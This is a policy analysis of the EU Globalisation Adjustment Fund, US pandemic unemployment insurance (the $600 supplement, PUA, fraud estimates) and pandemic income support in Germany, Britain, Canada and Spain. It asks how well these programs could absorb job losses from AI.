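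None of the 18 applications cited automation as the main cause of the job losses. Six cited a company's own crisis, five the pandemic, five globalization, one a takeover and one other changes in the market. Technology may have contributed to some of these losses without being reported, since governments no longer have to investigate the cause.

The case closest to technological job loss comes from Finland's paper industry. The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €1.1m rescue package for Finland's struggling paper workers* (2026) reports that Parliament approved €1.1 million for 351 laid-off workers in October 2026. Digitalization had reduced demand for paper without automating these workers' tasks, and the closed border with Russia had also hurt the industry. A program limited to automation would have had to decide whether such job losses qualified, but the EU did not have to.

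The rules on the size of layoffs are a bigger problem. Suppose a bank uses AI to eliminate 40 back-office jobs a month for a year. It would lay off 480 people, but only 160 in any four months, so the workers would not normally qualify. The 2026 law could cover them, because it counts planned layoffs and sets no four-month limit, but only if the bank asked for the money and paid its share. Neither route helps people the bank would otherwise have hired.

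The fund also has little experience helping young office workers. Of the 10,825 people governments planned to help in the 18 applications, 5% were under 30 and 18% had a university-level education. Most were men, largely because the layoffs were concentrated in industries such as car manufacturing.

### What the evaluations found

In the seven completed cases, about half of the people who received help were back at work when the help ended or soon after, with rates ranging from 16% to 71%. The European Commission gives a higher figure of 64% for 11 cases, including some under the older rules. That figure falls to 54% without the case of Estonian tourism workers, of whom 1,427 of 1,687 had found work. Many of them would probably have found work anyway once people began traveling again after the pandemic.

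Neither figure measures the fund's effect, because the Commission had no comparison group of similar workers who received no help. In a survey, half of the participants who had found jobs as employees said the support had helped them do so, but only about a third of participants responded. Hyman's study of TAA, which compared similar groups of workers, is much better evidence that longer retraining can benefit workers.

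### What happens after 2027

The fund's rules, including the new ones for workers at risk, expire at the end of 2027. Like TAA, the fund needs a new law to continue.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed moving most social programs into national plans in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. These plans would also cover farm subsidies and regional development. *Mapping and analysing the support to employment and social policies* (Begg, Crichton-Miller and Kerneïs, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, estimates that grants for social purposes would fall from about 12.5% of the budget to 7.8%. According to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, Parliament objected to combining farm and regional money and threatened to block the budget negotiations.

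If aid after mass layoffs moved into these plans, it would have to compete with farmers and infrastructure for money. The current fund sits outside the regular budget limits so that the EU can respond to unexpected layoffs. A seven-year plan would need another way to preserve that flexibility.

### Can Europe's welfare states absorb AI displacement?

The fund is tiny compared with the job losses that AI could cause. In 2023 and 2024, governments requested an average of about €3,800 per person from it, so €35 million a year would help about 9,300 people. *How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition* (Coakley, 2026) cites a German projection that AI could reshape or eliminate 1.6 million jobs in Germany alone over 15 years, or more than 100,000 a year.

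But the fund's size is a poor measure of how well Europe is prepared. National governments pay unemployment benefits, run employment offices and, in countries such as Germany, subsidize the wages of workers whose hours have been cut. They also control most employment and education policy, so the EU can only add to what they do. A small fund makes sense if the national programs are adequate.

In an interview for *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* (Schaefer, 2026), Pietro Valetto, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp who studies AI and the labor market, argued that Europe is less exposed than the United States because it has more comprehensive benefits, slower hiring and firing, and unions that can slow down a crisis. Existing taxes on profits, payrolls and consumption could pay for these benefits if growth is strong and labor institutions protect workers from replacement.

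A laid-off worker with a long employment record can usually draw benefits without new legislation, and national governments have supported large numbers of displaced workers before. The Netherlands did so partly through disability benefits, and Finland through extended unemployment benefits for older workers, but these programs were much better at replacing lost income than at getting people back to work.

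Rules that slow firing also mainly protect people who already have jobs. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer people, as they may be doing in the United States, strong job protection could shift more of the adjustment onto new graduates. Georgios Petropoulos, an economist who studies AI and European labor markets, told Schaefer that there was little sign of mass job loss but that people early in their careers were already especially exposed. Coakley adds that benefits designed around stable, long-term employment do not suit jobs that AI erodes gradually. For example, someone who loses a third of their work to AI may not count as unemployed.

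Valetto's argument about taxes is weakest if job losses are severe, because it assumes that institutions can prevent AI from replacing many workers. If they cannot, payroll tax revenue would fall as more people claimed benefits. Taxes on profits might make up the difference, but Valetto acknowledges that Europe will have few gains to share if its companies do not use AI. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for work, compared with 36% in Sweden and the Netherlands and 26% in Italy. According to an OpenAI study, Italy also has a relatively high share of jobs that AI could automate, so the countries that need the most help may be least able to pay for it.

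Existing welfare states seem able to support experienced workers through a moderate shock, but less able to help new graduates or cope with a large permanent fall in employment. Coakley wants the EU's 2028–2034 budget to set aside money for adjustment to AI. This would protect the money from competing demands and let the EU direct more of it to the countries under the most strain. But if only workers displaced by AI qualified, governments would have to prove why people had lost their jobs, as they did before 2021.

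## US unemployment benefits during the pandemic

In spring 2020, American unemployment insurance (UI) had to pay far more people within weeks than the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund has helped in its history. *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) reports that claims rose from 2 million in February to 30 million in May and June. The 30 million figure is too high because some states counted the same person under two programs. Even so, UI benefits that spring equaled 9% of all employees' pay, about four times the previous record.

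The Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act, which President Trump signed on March 27, 2020, expanded UI. It added $600 a week to every benefit until late July and gave 13 more weeks of payments to people who had used up their state benefits. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which paid up to 39 weeks of benefits to self-employed people and others whom UI normally excludes. The federal government paid for all of this, but state agencies ran it. In 2020 the weekly supplements cost $282 billion, PUA $80 billion and the extra weeks $29 billion.

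The extra weeks are a case of layering. Before the pandemic, most states paid benefits for up to 26 weeks, but the limit was 12 weeks in Florida and North Carolina and 30 in Massachusetts. Congress added 13 weeks to whatever a state already offered, so a worker could collect for 25 weeks in Florida and 43 in Massachusetts. The Extended Benefits program of 1970 could then add up to 13 more. That program has an automatic trigger, a rule that expands a benefit when an indicator such as the unemployment rate crosses a set level. By the end of May, 44 states had qualified. Congress later lengthened its own extension from 13 weeks to 53.

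### Why everyone got the same $600

Senate Democrats had first asked for benefits that would replace each worker's full wage. Their lead negotiator, Ron Wyden, said in a statement that Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia had told them state computer systems were too outdated to do this (Senate Finance Committee, 2020). The Labor Department gave the House the same advice. States would find it "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" to pay each person a different supplement, according to a memo reported by WGBH (2020).

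The negotiators therefore chose one amount for everyone. The average state benefit was $378 a week at the end of 2019, so another $600 brought it to $978, close to the average worker's wage. In the Senate, 47 Republicans voted to cap benefits at a worker's former pay. But states said they would need six to eight months to set up such a cap, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020).

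A flat supplement replaces a larger share of a low earner's former wage than of a high earner's. Suppose a state replaces half of a worker's former wage, up to $500 a week. The table shows what two workers would receive, with the replacement rate (the benefit as a share of their former wage) in brackets.

| | Earned $400 a week | Earned $2,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| State benefit alone | $200 (50%) | $500 (25%) |
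| With the $600 supplement | $800 (200%) | $1,100 (55%) |
| With $600, capped at former pay | $400 (100%) | $1,100 (55%) |
| With a $300 supplement | $500 (125%) | $800 (40%) |

In this state, anyone who had earned less than $1,100 a week would get more from UI than from their old job.

The real figures were similar. In the spring of 2020 the economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that 68% of eligible unemployed workers would receive more than they had earned, and that the median worker would receive 134% of their former wage. Ganong and colleagues' 2022 chapter gives a median of 145%, compared with 50% under ordinary UI. For the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the typical rate was above 200%. These payments protected the people with the least savings, but they were unfair to those who kept working. A grocery clerk could earn less than a former colleague received on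 UI, while facing a greater risk of infection.

Computers were one obstacle to a percentage formula, and differences between state benefits were another. In RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020), the economist Kathryn Edwards pointed out that states already calculate each applicant's average wage, so working out 85% of it would be easy. The harder problem was that maximum weekly benefits ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $823 in Massachusetts. To bring a worker who earned $1,000 a week up to 85% of that wage, the federal government would have to add $615 in Mississippi but only $350 in a state that paid $500. States with low benefits, which also keep employers' taxes low, would get the larger subsidy, and a flat sum avoided an argument over that.

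Old software explains why Congress chose a flat sum in March, but it is a weaker explanation for keeping one, partly because the time states needed had fallen by the summer. In July the state agencies' association estimated that most states could introduce a percentage formula in eight to 20 weeks, though some would need the rest of the year, according to Bloomberg. About 18 weeks had passed since the CARES Act. If Congress had told states in March to prepare a formula for August, many might have had one ready, although their programmers were also dealing with record claims. In Bloomberg Law's *State Unemployment Officials Unite Against Wage-Replacement Plan*, all four state officials asked about a formula preferred a flat supplement.

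### Borrowing the rules for disasters

Congress modeled PUA, which paid people whom UI excludes, on Disaster Unemployment Assistance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2020). That program helps people who lose work because of a hurricane, flood or other major disaster and cannot get ordinary benefits. The CARES Act applied the disaster program's regulations to PUA, replacing the word "disaster" with "pandemic", and adopted its minimum benefit, which depends on each state's average UI payment. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 16-20* (2020) asked states to use the disaster program's application and appeal procedures as far as possible.

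The disaster rules also affected who qualified. After a flood, officials ask whether it stopped someone from working. PUA applicants likewise needed a reason connected with COVID-19, and the department's letter listed ten, such as caring for a child whose school had closed. One reason covered people who lost a job they were due to start because of the pandemic. Some new graduates could therefore collect benefits without any work history, which ordinary UI does not allow. But a graduate who had applied everywhere and received no offers fit none of the ten reasons. A version of PUA for AI displacement would also exclude such graduates if it copied these rules.

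PUA took longer to start than the $600 supplement because states had to set up a separate program while handling a record number of claims. By mid-May, 34 states had reported recipients, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*. Once running, PUA accounted for about 40% of all claims, though double counting may inflate that share. It eventually paid out $131.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* (2022).

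Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) was a partial exception to path dependence. It had its own eligibility rules and federal money, but it relied on state unemployment insurance agencies and an older program's regulations, and Congress let it end with the emergency.

### The supplement of August 2020

The $600 supplement expired in late July while Congress was still arguing over its replacement. On August 8, President Trump ordered the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay a smaller supplement, called Lost Wages Assistance, from the government's disaster-relief fund.

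Disaster law determined much of the design of the $300 weekly supplement, as the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) explains. States have to pay a quarter of the cost of this type of aid. They could cover their share by adding $100 a week to the federal $300, or by counting unemployment benefits they were already paying. Only Kentucky, Montana and two territories added the $100. Funding was also capped at $44 billion, whereas the CARES Act had set no cap on funding for its $600 supplement.

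The August supplement of $300 a week excluded some of the lowest-paid workers, because it went only to people whose existing benefit was at least $100 a week. Under the CARES Act, anyone with a benefit of at least $1 a week had received the full $600 supplement.

The president's order funded the supplement without a new vote in Congress and required states to pay it through their UI systems. FEMA issued its first grants within 11 days, but Marketplace (2020) reported that five weeks after the announcement only about 20 states had paid anyone. By then the six weeks that the supplement covered were over, so most people received it as back pay. Every state except South Dakota took part, and the total came to $36.5 billion.

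### Speed and backlogs

UI nevertheless paid out a lot of money quickly. Benefits came to $48 billion in April 2020, the first full month after the CARES Act, and reached almost $120 billion a month at their peak. They totaled $572 billion for 2020, more than twice the $275 billion that households received in stimulus checks.

States managed this partly by relaxing or suspending three of their usual rules. They normally ask former employers to confirm why someone left, require claimants to look for work and pay nothing for the first week. Congress also gave state agencies $1 billion for administration and let them hire more staff. Phone lines still jammed, computer systems crashed and many people waited weeks for their first payment.

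An existing program was much less useful when employers had little experience with it. In 2020, 27 states had work-sharing schemes, which pay partial unemployment benefits to workers whose employers cut their hours instead of laying them off. Under the CARES Act, the federal government covered the full cost of these benefits, and the workers could also get the extra $600 a week. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that few employers had signed up by late April, partly because many did not understand the scheme and partly because state offices were overwhelmed with ordinary claims.

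### Effects on spending and work

The backlogs helped economists measure the effects of the benefits. *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) used anonymized records from Chase bank accounts to compare people who had lost their jobs at the same time but waited different lengths of time for their benefits. It also compared unemployed people with similar people who were still working, before and after each change in the supplement.

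People spent 27 to 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month, depending on the comparison. Spending usually falls when someone loses a job, but it rose among people receiving the $600 supplement. The researchers calculate that the supplements account for more than a fifth of the recovery in total consumer spending.

UI also reduced hardship. According to official figures, it lowered the 2020 poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points. This is probably an underestimate, because the underlying survey captured only 40% of UI benefits. *Association Between Receipt of Unemployment Insurance and Food Insecurity* (Raifman, Bor and Venkataramani, 2021) followed 1,119 adults who had lost work and found that receiving UI was associated with a 35% relative decline in food insecurity, though people who managed to get benefits may have differed from those who did not.

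The supplements had a small effect on job search. When the $600 supplement ended, the share of recipients who found a new job each week rose from 1.6% to 2.4%, compared with about 5% before the pandemic. After allowing for other causes, Ganong and colleagues estimate that the supplements lowered this rate by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. Without the $600, about 840,000 more people would have been working in July 2020, when employment was 13 million below its February level.

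Some of the reasons for this small effect would not apply to AI displacement. About 70% of people who left UI for work in the second quarter of 2020 returned to their previous employer, which would seldom happen if AI were doing their old job. But employers were also hiring few people, and workers knew the supplement was temporary. These two conditions explain about half of the difference between this estimate and earlier, larger ones, and Ganong and colleagues expect them to matter in future recessions too. Their results therefore support a temporary supplement when jobs are scarce, but are much weaker evidence about a benefit that replaces 145% of wages for years.

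### How much was fraud

The most thorough estimate of fraud comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud totaled $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the roughly $900 billion in benefits paid. GAO compared a sample of payments with other federal databases and used a statistical model to estimate the national total.

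The Labor Department objected to the sampling and said the result was probably too high. GAO disagreed, but acknowledged that nobody will ever know the full amount. GAO's earlier estimate was $60 billion. It had applied the low end of the fraud rate in regular UI to all the programs, which did not account for how much easier PUA was to defraud. By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's newer estimate.

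Much of the fraud came from organized groups that filed claims with stolen identities, often in several states at once. The existing system was partly to blame, since about 11% of UI payments were improper even before the pandemic, though that figure includes honest mistakes. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA Did Not Implement Controls to Prevent More than $3.7 Billion* (2022) found that the August supplement had the same weaknesses because FEMA relied on the states to check claims. Of the roughly $30 billion that the 21 audited agencies paid, $3.3 billion was potentially fraudulent.

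But Congress also removed safeguards that the existing programs had. Disaster Unemployment Assistance requires proof that an applicant had been working, while PUA at first let people declare that they qualified, according to U.S. Department of Labor guidance. Congress did not require states to verify PUA applicants' identities until December 2020 (U.S. Department of Labor's *UIPL 16-20 Change 4*). Applicants could also claim benefits for weeks as far back as late January, so someone using a stolen identity could collect a large first payment.

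Strict checks in April 2020 would have reduced fraud but also kept money from many people who could not pay their rent. With better data, such as immediate access to self-employed people's tax records, states could have paid real applicants quickly and rejected many false ones.

### How the aid ended

Congress restored a $300 supplement at the end of December 2020 and later extended it, with PUA and the extra weeks, until September 6, 2021. But 26 states withdrew in June or July, when many employers were struggling to fill jobs and critics said the benefits were keeping people at home. Withdrawing saved the states nothing on the benefits themselves, which were fully federally funded. State officials could end these federal benefits early because the programs, built on the federal-state partnership of 1935, operated through voluntary agreements between each state and the Labor Department.

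About two-thirds of UI recipients in those states lost all their benefits, and the rest lost the $300. A study of low-income workers by the economist Kyle Coombs and colleagues found that the early cutoff led between four and five people to find jobs for every 35 who lost benefits. Over eight weeks, the average unemployed worker in the study lost $1,385 in benefits, earned $93 more and spent $678 less. Holzer, Hubbard and Strain used a national survey and found a larger effect on job finding. Both studies imply that the unemployment rate that August would have been only about 0.3 percentage points lower if every state had withdrawn early.

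### What remained afterwards

None of the new benefits became permanent. Self-employed people lost their coverage again, and the states regained full control of how much UI pays. Ganong and colleagues recommended a permanent version of PUA, partly so that states could build and test it before the next emergency, but Congress has not created one. It also has not adopted a standing supplement or a national minimum benefit, despite several bills since 2021.

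By July 2023 the Labor Department had given states about $1.4 billion in grants to improve their unemployment systems, for purposes such as detecting fraud and paying claims on time. But in June 2023 Congress took back hundreds of millions of dollars in assistance as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). GAO said this would make future fraud harder to prevent. By September 2023 the Labor Department had not fully carried out 16 of the 26 improvements to UI that GAO had recommended since 2018.

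Some states then made regular benefits less generous. Iowa cut the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 16 in 2022, and Arkansas later cut its maximum from 16 weeks to 12. Kentucky replaced its 26-week maximum with one that ranges from 12 to 24 weeks, depending on the state's unemployment rate. That formula could work badly for AI displacement, because an accountant who loses a job to AI while hiring at restaurants and hospitals keeps the unemployment rate low would get fewer weeks of benefits. Michigan instead raised its maximum from 20 weeks to 26 and increased its weekly benefits.

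Policy feedback probably did little to protect the larger benefits because most of the tens of millions of people who received them were back at work within months and no longer needed UI. Retirees, by contrast, draw Social Security for the rest of their lives.

### Whether UI would cope with AI displacement

*AI and the Policy Apocalypse*, a commentary from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that unemployment insurance (UI) will withstand AI job loss because it withstood the pandemic. About 20 million people lost their jobs in April 2020, and according to the commentary, AI will not displace that many in a single month.

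The argument is right that having a system in place helped. State agencies already had wage records, claims staff and a way to send payments, and a new agency could hardly have acquired all of these by April. But the system coped with the help of roughly $400 billion in additional federal benefits in 2020. With ordinary UI alone, the typical recipient would have received about half of their former wage, and most people on PUA would have received nothing. The pandemic therefore shows that UI can deliver emergency aid after Congress approves it, but not that UI is adequate as it stands.

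Wyden instead suggested that Congress consider having a federal agency administer the benefits. A single federal system could calculate a supplement once, without waiting for 53 agencies to reprogram their computers. But it would take years to build, and it would not settle the dispute over state benefit levels and taxes that Edwards described.

AI displacement would probably give governments more time to prepare than the pandemic did. Most states needed eight to 20 weeks to implement a percentage formula, which was too long when rent was due in April 2020 but is short compared with a change that takes several years. If Congress responded to AI job losses with another flat supplement, the reason would more likely be political disagreement or a failure to prepare than old software.

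A slower shock would also put less pressure on legislators. In March 2020, new claims jumped to nearly 7 million in a single week and the cause was obvious. If AI mainly reduces hiring, claims may never spike like that, and they will leave out many of the people affected.

The pandemic also did not test UI against permanent job loss. Claims were roughly back to normal by the end of 2021. In a state that paid 26 weeks of regular benefits, the federal extension raised the maximum to 79 weeks, about a year and a half. Most restaurants and hotels reopened within that time, but a translator who loses a job to AI might never get it back.

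## Pandemic income support in Germany, Britain, Canada and Spain

In March 2020 Germany, Britain, Canada and Spain faced much the same problem as the United States. Their governments had closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19, and millions of people needed an income until those businesses reopened. The four responses differed a good deal, mostly in ways that reflected the institutions each country already had.

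| Country | Main response | What already existed | Main gap | Still in force in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Short-time work benefit of 60% to 87% of lost pay | The same benefit, with tighter rules | Self-employed people, who had to claim means-tested support | The short-time work benefit |
| Britain | Furlough grants of 80% of pay, up to £2,500 a month | Payroll tax records, but no similar program | People between jobs and many self-employed people | Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, but not furlough |
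| Canada | Flat benefit of C$500 a week | Employment insurance and tax accounts | People who had earned less than C$5,000 | Employment insurance, but not the flat benefit |
| Spain | Furlough benefit of 70% of pay, then a national minimum income | A furlough system and regional minimum incomes | People whose unemployment benefits ran out | The furlough system and the minimum income |

Spain's economy shrank more than most, but the severity of the shock does not seem to explain how much governments spent. *Policy, power and pandemic* (Clegg, Durazzi and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 mainly European countries and found no strong link between emergency spending and COVID-19 deaths, public debt or the party in power, though 12 countries are too few to rule such effects out. The bigger differences were in who got the money and how.

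### Germany's short-time work benefit

When a German company has too little work, it can cut its employees' hours instead of dismissing them. The company pays for the hours they still work, and the short-time work benefit replaces 60% of the take-home pay they lose, or 67% if they have children. For example, a woman without children who normally takes home €2,000 a month and has her hours halved would get €1,000 in pay and €600 in benefit.

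In March 2020 the German parliament voted unanimously to let more companies claim short-time work benefits and to include temporary agency workers. Trade unions complained that 60% of lost net pay was too low, and in May the government raised the rate to 70% from the fourth month and 80% from the seventh, with a further 7 points for parents. At the 2020 peak, 15% of German employees were on short-time work. Germany also extended unemployment benefits by three months for people whose benefits ran out between May and December.

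The short-time work benefit covers only workers who pay social security contributions, so it left out most self-employed people. Germany sent them to its means-tested basic income support and relaxed the rules, for example by allowing a single applicant to have up to €60,000 in assets. Belgium's welfare system has similar origins, but Belgium already had an insurance scheme for the self-employed and used that instead, according to *Social policy in the face of a global pandemic* (Béland, Cantillon and colleagues, 2021). Both governments adapted existing programmes, but Belgium's suited the self-employed better.

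Many other European countries expanded similar schemes. In April 2020 these schemes covered 42 million people, or one in five employees in the EU, compared with 1.5 million at the worst point of the 2008 financial crisis. *Short-time working* (Ebbinghaus and Lehner, 2022) cites early estimates that job losses would have been 50% to 100% higher without the schemes.

Short-time work could help people who lose only some of their hours to AI, but it works best when the employer expects the hours to come back. If AI has permanently replaced half of the work in an office, the benefit mainly postpones layoffs, unless employees use the time to train for something else.

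### Britain's furlough scheme

Britain had been without a short-time work scheme since the early 1980s. On March 20, 2020, the government announced one, the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough. It paid employers 80% of the wages of staff who could not work, up to £2,500 a month. Claims opened on April 20, and the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), paid 99.5% of them within six working days. At the peak that spring, about 30% of eligible employees were on furlough. According to the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), HMRC's IT staff set up the scheme in four weeks, while a major project normally takes them about 18 months.

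HMRC could move this fast because it already had most of the data it needed. British employers report their staff's pay to HMRC every payday, so it had a recent record of who worked where and how much they earned. The Treasury had no plan for protecting jobs in a pandemic, but it drew on plans for financial crises, draft work on wage subsidies and Germany's experience.

HMRC's records affected the design of the furlough scheme. Employers could easily state an employee's normal salary, but reporting the hours each person worked would have meant more paperwork and more opportunities for fraud. So until July 2020, when it allowed part-time furlough, the government paid only for people who stopped work completely for at least three weeks. Under that rule, a restaurant with enough takeaway orders to keep everyone on half time got nothing unless it sent some of them home altogether. Clegg and colleagues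 think this rule is a likely reason furlough was so expensive. The scheme cost about 2% of GDP in 2020, twice as much as the French short-time work scheme, which covered a larger share of employees at its peak.

Gaps in the government's records also left some people without support. The National Audit Office estimates that up to 2.9 million people did not qualify for furlough or for a parallel grant to the self-employed. About 1.3 million missed out because HMRC lacked the data to check their claims. They included 400,000 short-term contractors between jobs, 700,000 company directors who paid themselves partly in dividends, and 200,000 people who had only recently become self-employed. The other 1.6 million were self-employed people whom ministers chose to exclude, most of them because they had more income from other sources than from their business.

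Restricting the money to existing taxpayers probably reduced fraud. Furlough and the self-employed grants cost £96.9 billion and supported 14.6 million jobs and self-employed people, according to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022). HMRC estimated fraud and error at £4.5 billion, or just under 5%. In the United States, fraud alone took an estimated 11% to 15% of pandemic unemployment benefits, though the two governments used different methods. But HMRC could not tell from payroll records whether furloughed employees were still working. In a survey for the National Audit Office, 9% of furloughed employees said they had worked at their employer's request, which broke the rules.

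In September 2020 the British government tried to replace furlough with a scheme closer to the German model. Employees would have to work at least a third of their normal hours, and employers would pay for those hours plus a third of the rest, or about 55% of normal wages for someone working the minimum. This gave employers a reason to dismiss people, because three employees each working a third of their hours would cost about 165% of a full-time wage, while one of them could do the same work full-time for 100%. Ministers softened the terms in October, then extended furlough instead on the day it was due to close.

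Britain's chancellor, Rishi Sunak, wanted to subsidize only "viable" jobs, but it was hard to prove which jobs were viable. A wage subsidy for AI displacement would have the same problem, since neither officials nor employers could be sure which jobs AI would eventually take over.

People who lost their jobs received much less support than those on furlough. Hick and Murphy (2021), in *Common shock, different paths*, calculate that a single person on furlough could receive up to about £500 a week after tax, while one on Universal Credit received £94, not counting help with housing or children. The £94 included a temporary increase of £20, and households with savings of £16,000 or more could not get Universal Credit at all. Since employers decided whether to furlough people or dismiss them, two colleagues with the same salary could have very different incomes.

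Britain's new furlough scheme ended in September 2021. The government withdrew Universal Credit's extra £20 a week in October but almost immediately raised the benefit for people in work, at a cost of £2 billion a year, so the existing program kept part of its expansion.

### Canada's flat benefit

Canada already had a national employment insurance program, but the government decided not to rely on its usual rules. Officials calculated that millions of people would not qualify, including the self-employed and parents at home with children whose schools had closed. The employment department said the standard checks would also have taken months. More than 6 million applications arrived between March 15 and April 19, 2020. In a committee transcript on openparliament.ca, an MP says an official had said the program's computer system was 50 years old.

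The government instead created the Canada Emergency Response Benefit, which paid every recipient the same C$500 a week. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Emergency Response Benefit* (2021), ministers announced emergency support on March 18, the law took effect on March 25, applications opened on April 6 and the first payments went out on April 8. Applicants had to have earned at least C$5,000 in 2019 or in the previous 12 months, and to declare that they had stopped working because of the pandemic. They did not have to provide documents, and officials left most of the checking until later.

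Canada still used its existing institutions to deliver the new benefit. People who qualified for employment insurance received it under an amendment to the insurance law, while everyone else applied under a separate law that the tax agency administered. The benefit was a flat C$500 a week, close to the C$470 that employment insurance had paid on average. Workers therefore received the same amount whether they had earned C$400 or C$2,000 a week.

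The first version of Canada's emergency benefit left out seasonal workers, people whose employment insurance was running out, and people who were ready to work but could not find a job because of the pandemic. The government extended it to the first two groups on April 15. It also let recipients earn up to C$1,000 every four weeks, because the original rules had discouraged people from taking any work. Canada later created a separate emergency benefit for students, which also covered recent graduates who could not find work. This is one of the few examples of support for unemployed recent graduates, a group that AI displacement may affect first.

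The Canada Emergency Response Benefit had cost about C$74 billion by October 4, 2020, the day after it ended. The government had expected its original emergency programs to last only a few months, but it extended programs and added new ones as new waves of infection arrived, and was still making payments well into 2022, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Specific COVID-19 Benefits* (2022). None of these programs became permanent, and most self-employed Canadians still have no insurance against losing their work.

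Canada's unemployment rate rose from 6.3% to 13% in the first wave of the pandemic, while Britain's stayed at about 4%. The gap exaggerates the difference in how many people had stopped working, because people on furlough counted as employed. It also shows how the choice of program can affect the figures that governments watch for signs of job loss.

### Spain's furloughs and minimum income

Spain already had a furlough system, ERTE, that let companies suspend employees or cut their hours. In March 2020 the government simplified applications, reduced employers' social security contributions and opened the scheme to temporary workers. Employees received 70% of their previous wages through the unemployment insurance system, even if they had not contributed long enough to qualify normally. At the peak, nearly 20% of Spanish employees were on the scheme.

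People in Spain who were already unemployed got much less help. About 550,000 of them ran out of benefits between March and September 2020. The government did not approve compensation until November, and only about 260,000 people could claim it. It paid €430 a month for up to three months. Germany, by contrast, had agreed in May to extend unemployment benefits automatically.

Spain's regions ran their own minimum income schemes for poor households, but these were fragmented and bureaucratic. They supported only 297,000 households in 2019 and 72,000 more during 2020. In June 2020 parliament approved a national benefit, the Minimum Living Income, which guaranteed between €462 and €1,015 a month depending on the family. Every party voted for it except the far-right Vox, which abstained.

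The left-wing party Podemos had asked in April for a temporary payment to poor households while officials designed the permanent one. Podemos's larger coalition partner controlled the social security ministry, which refused because it wanted time to work out the rules. The money therefore arrived well after the first lockdown had ended, and the new benefit then had administrative delays.

### Existing programs and existing records

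Germany already had a program it could expand. Britain had no such program, but it had the administrative capacity to identify people, check their circumstances and pay them. Canada had both, and it used its administrative capacity but set aside most of its program's rules. Spain had a furlough system it could expand but no national system for assessing and paying poor households, which helps explain why its minimum income took so long.

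When a government expands an old program, it usually keeps the program's formula and assumptions about who deserves help. If it uses payroll records instead, it can choose a new formula, but it will struggle to reach anyone the records leave out. Britain's basic unemployment benefit had been about £74 a week, but this hardly limited the furlough scheme, which paid 80% of wages. The scheme still missed people who had changed jobs or started a business too recently to appear in the records.

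Good records may also weaken path dependence. Arthur's first condition for increasing returns was high set-up costs, and a database that can support many programs lowers the cost of creating each new one. British officials could create a new benefit without years of preparation, so they did not have to rely on an inadequate old one.

Having a program ready still saved time. The National Audit Office contacted its counterparts in 20 countries and found that most had started their schemes faster than Britain, almost always by adapting existing programs. Canada introduced a new benefit quickly, partly because a flat payment requires little information. Britain took a month to start paying a percentage of wages and almost seven weeks to open its grants for the self-employed, who report their income to HMRC only once a year.

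If AI displaced workers, a government with up-to-date payroll records could see that someone's pay had fallen and start paying them without first establishing why. American states usually receive wage reports only every three months, so they would be slower to respond. Payroll records would not identify a graduate who had never been hired, but tax or student records might. Governments can also take years to start collecting better data. In 2020 HMRC planned to collect quarterly reports from self-employed people from April 2023, but the government later postponed the start to April 2026.

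### How much path dependence explains

The broadest evidence comes from *Path dependence or steps for major reforms* (Mäntyneva, Ketonen and Hiilamo, 2023), which classified 169 national measures from 2020 in ten rich countries. Of these measures, 76% adjusted an existing benefit (for example, by raising the amount), 15% extended one to new groups, and 9% were new. The ten countries included Germany, Britain, Spain and the United States, but not Canada.

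That strongly supports the prediction if every measure counts equally. But the study counts furlough, which supported millions of jobs, as one measure, the same as a Finnish supplement of €75 a month. New programs would make up much more than 9% if measures were weighted by cost. Some classifications are also debatable. The study discusses Britain's grants for the self-employed as an extension of existing protection, although HMRC had to create them from scratch.

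Other researchers study particular policies and disagree about how to interpret the new ones. Ebbinghaus and Lehner find that governments in continental, southern and Nordic Europe often adjusted existing job-retention schemes, while Britain created a new one. Hick and Murphy agree that furlough was new but trace it to Britain's existing system. Unemployment benefits were too low for middle-income workers to live on, so the government needed another way to support them. In this view, gaps in an existing system can shape a response as much as its programs do.

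Ireland is a useful test of that argument, because its benefits were also too low for many middle-income workers. It also introduced a wage subsidy, but relied more on a new unemployment payment, which soon rose to €350 a week, compared with €203 for ordinary claimants. People who lost their jobs therefore received almost as much as those whose employers kept them on. Hick and Murphy connect this to Ireland's habit of raising benefit rates at each budget and to an electoral system that makes politicians more responsive. If this plausible explanation is right, a gap in the old system shows that a government will need something new, but not what it will choose.

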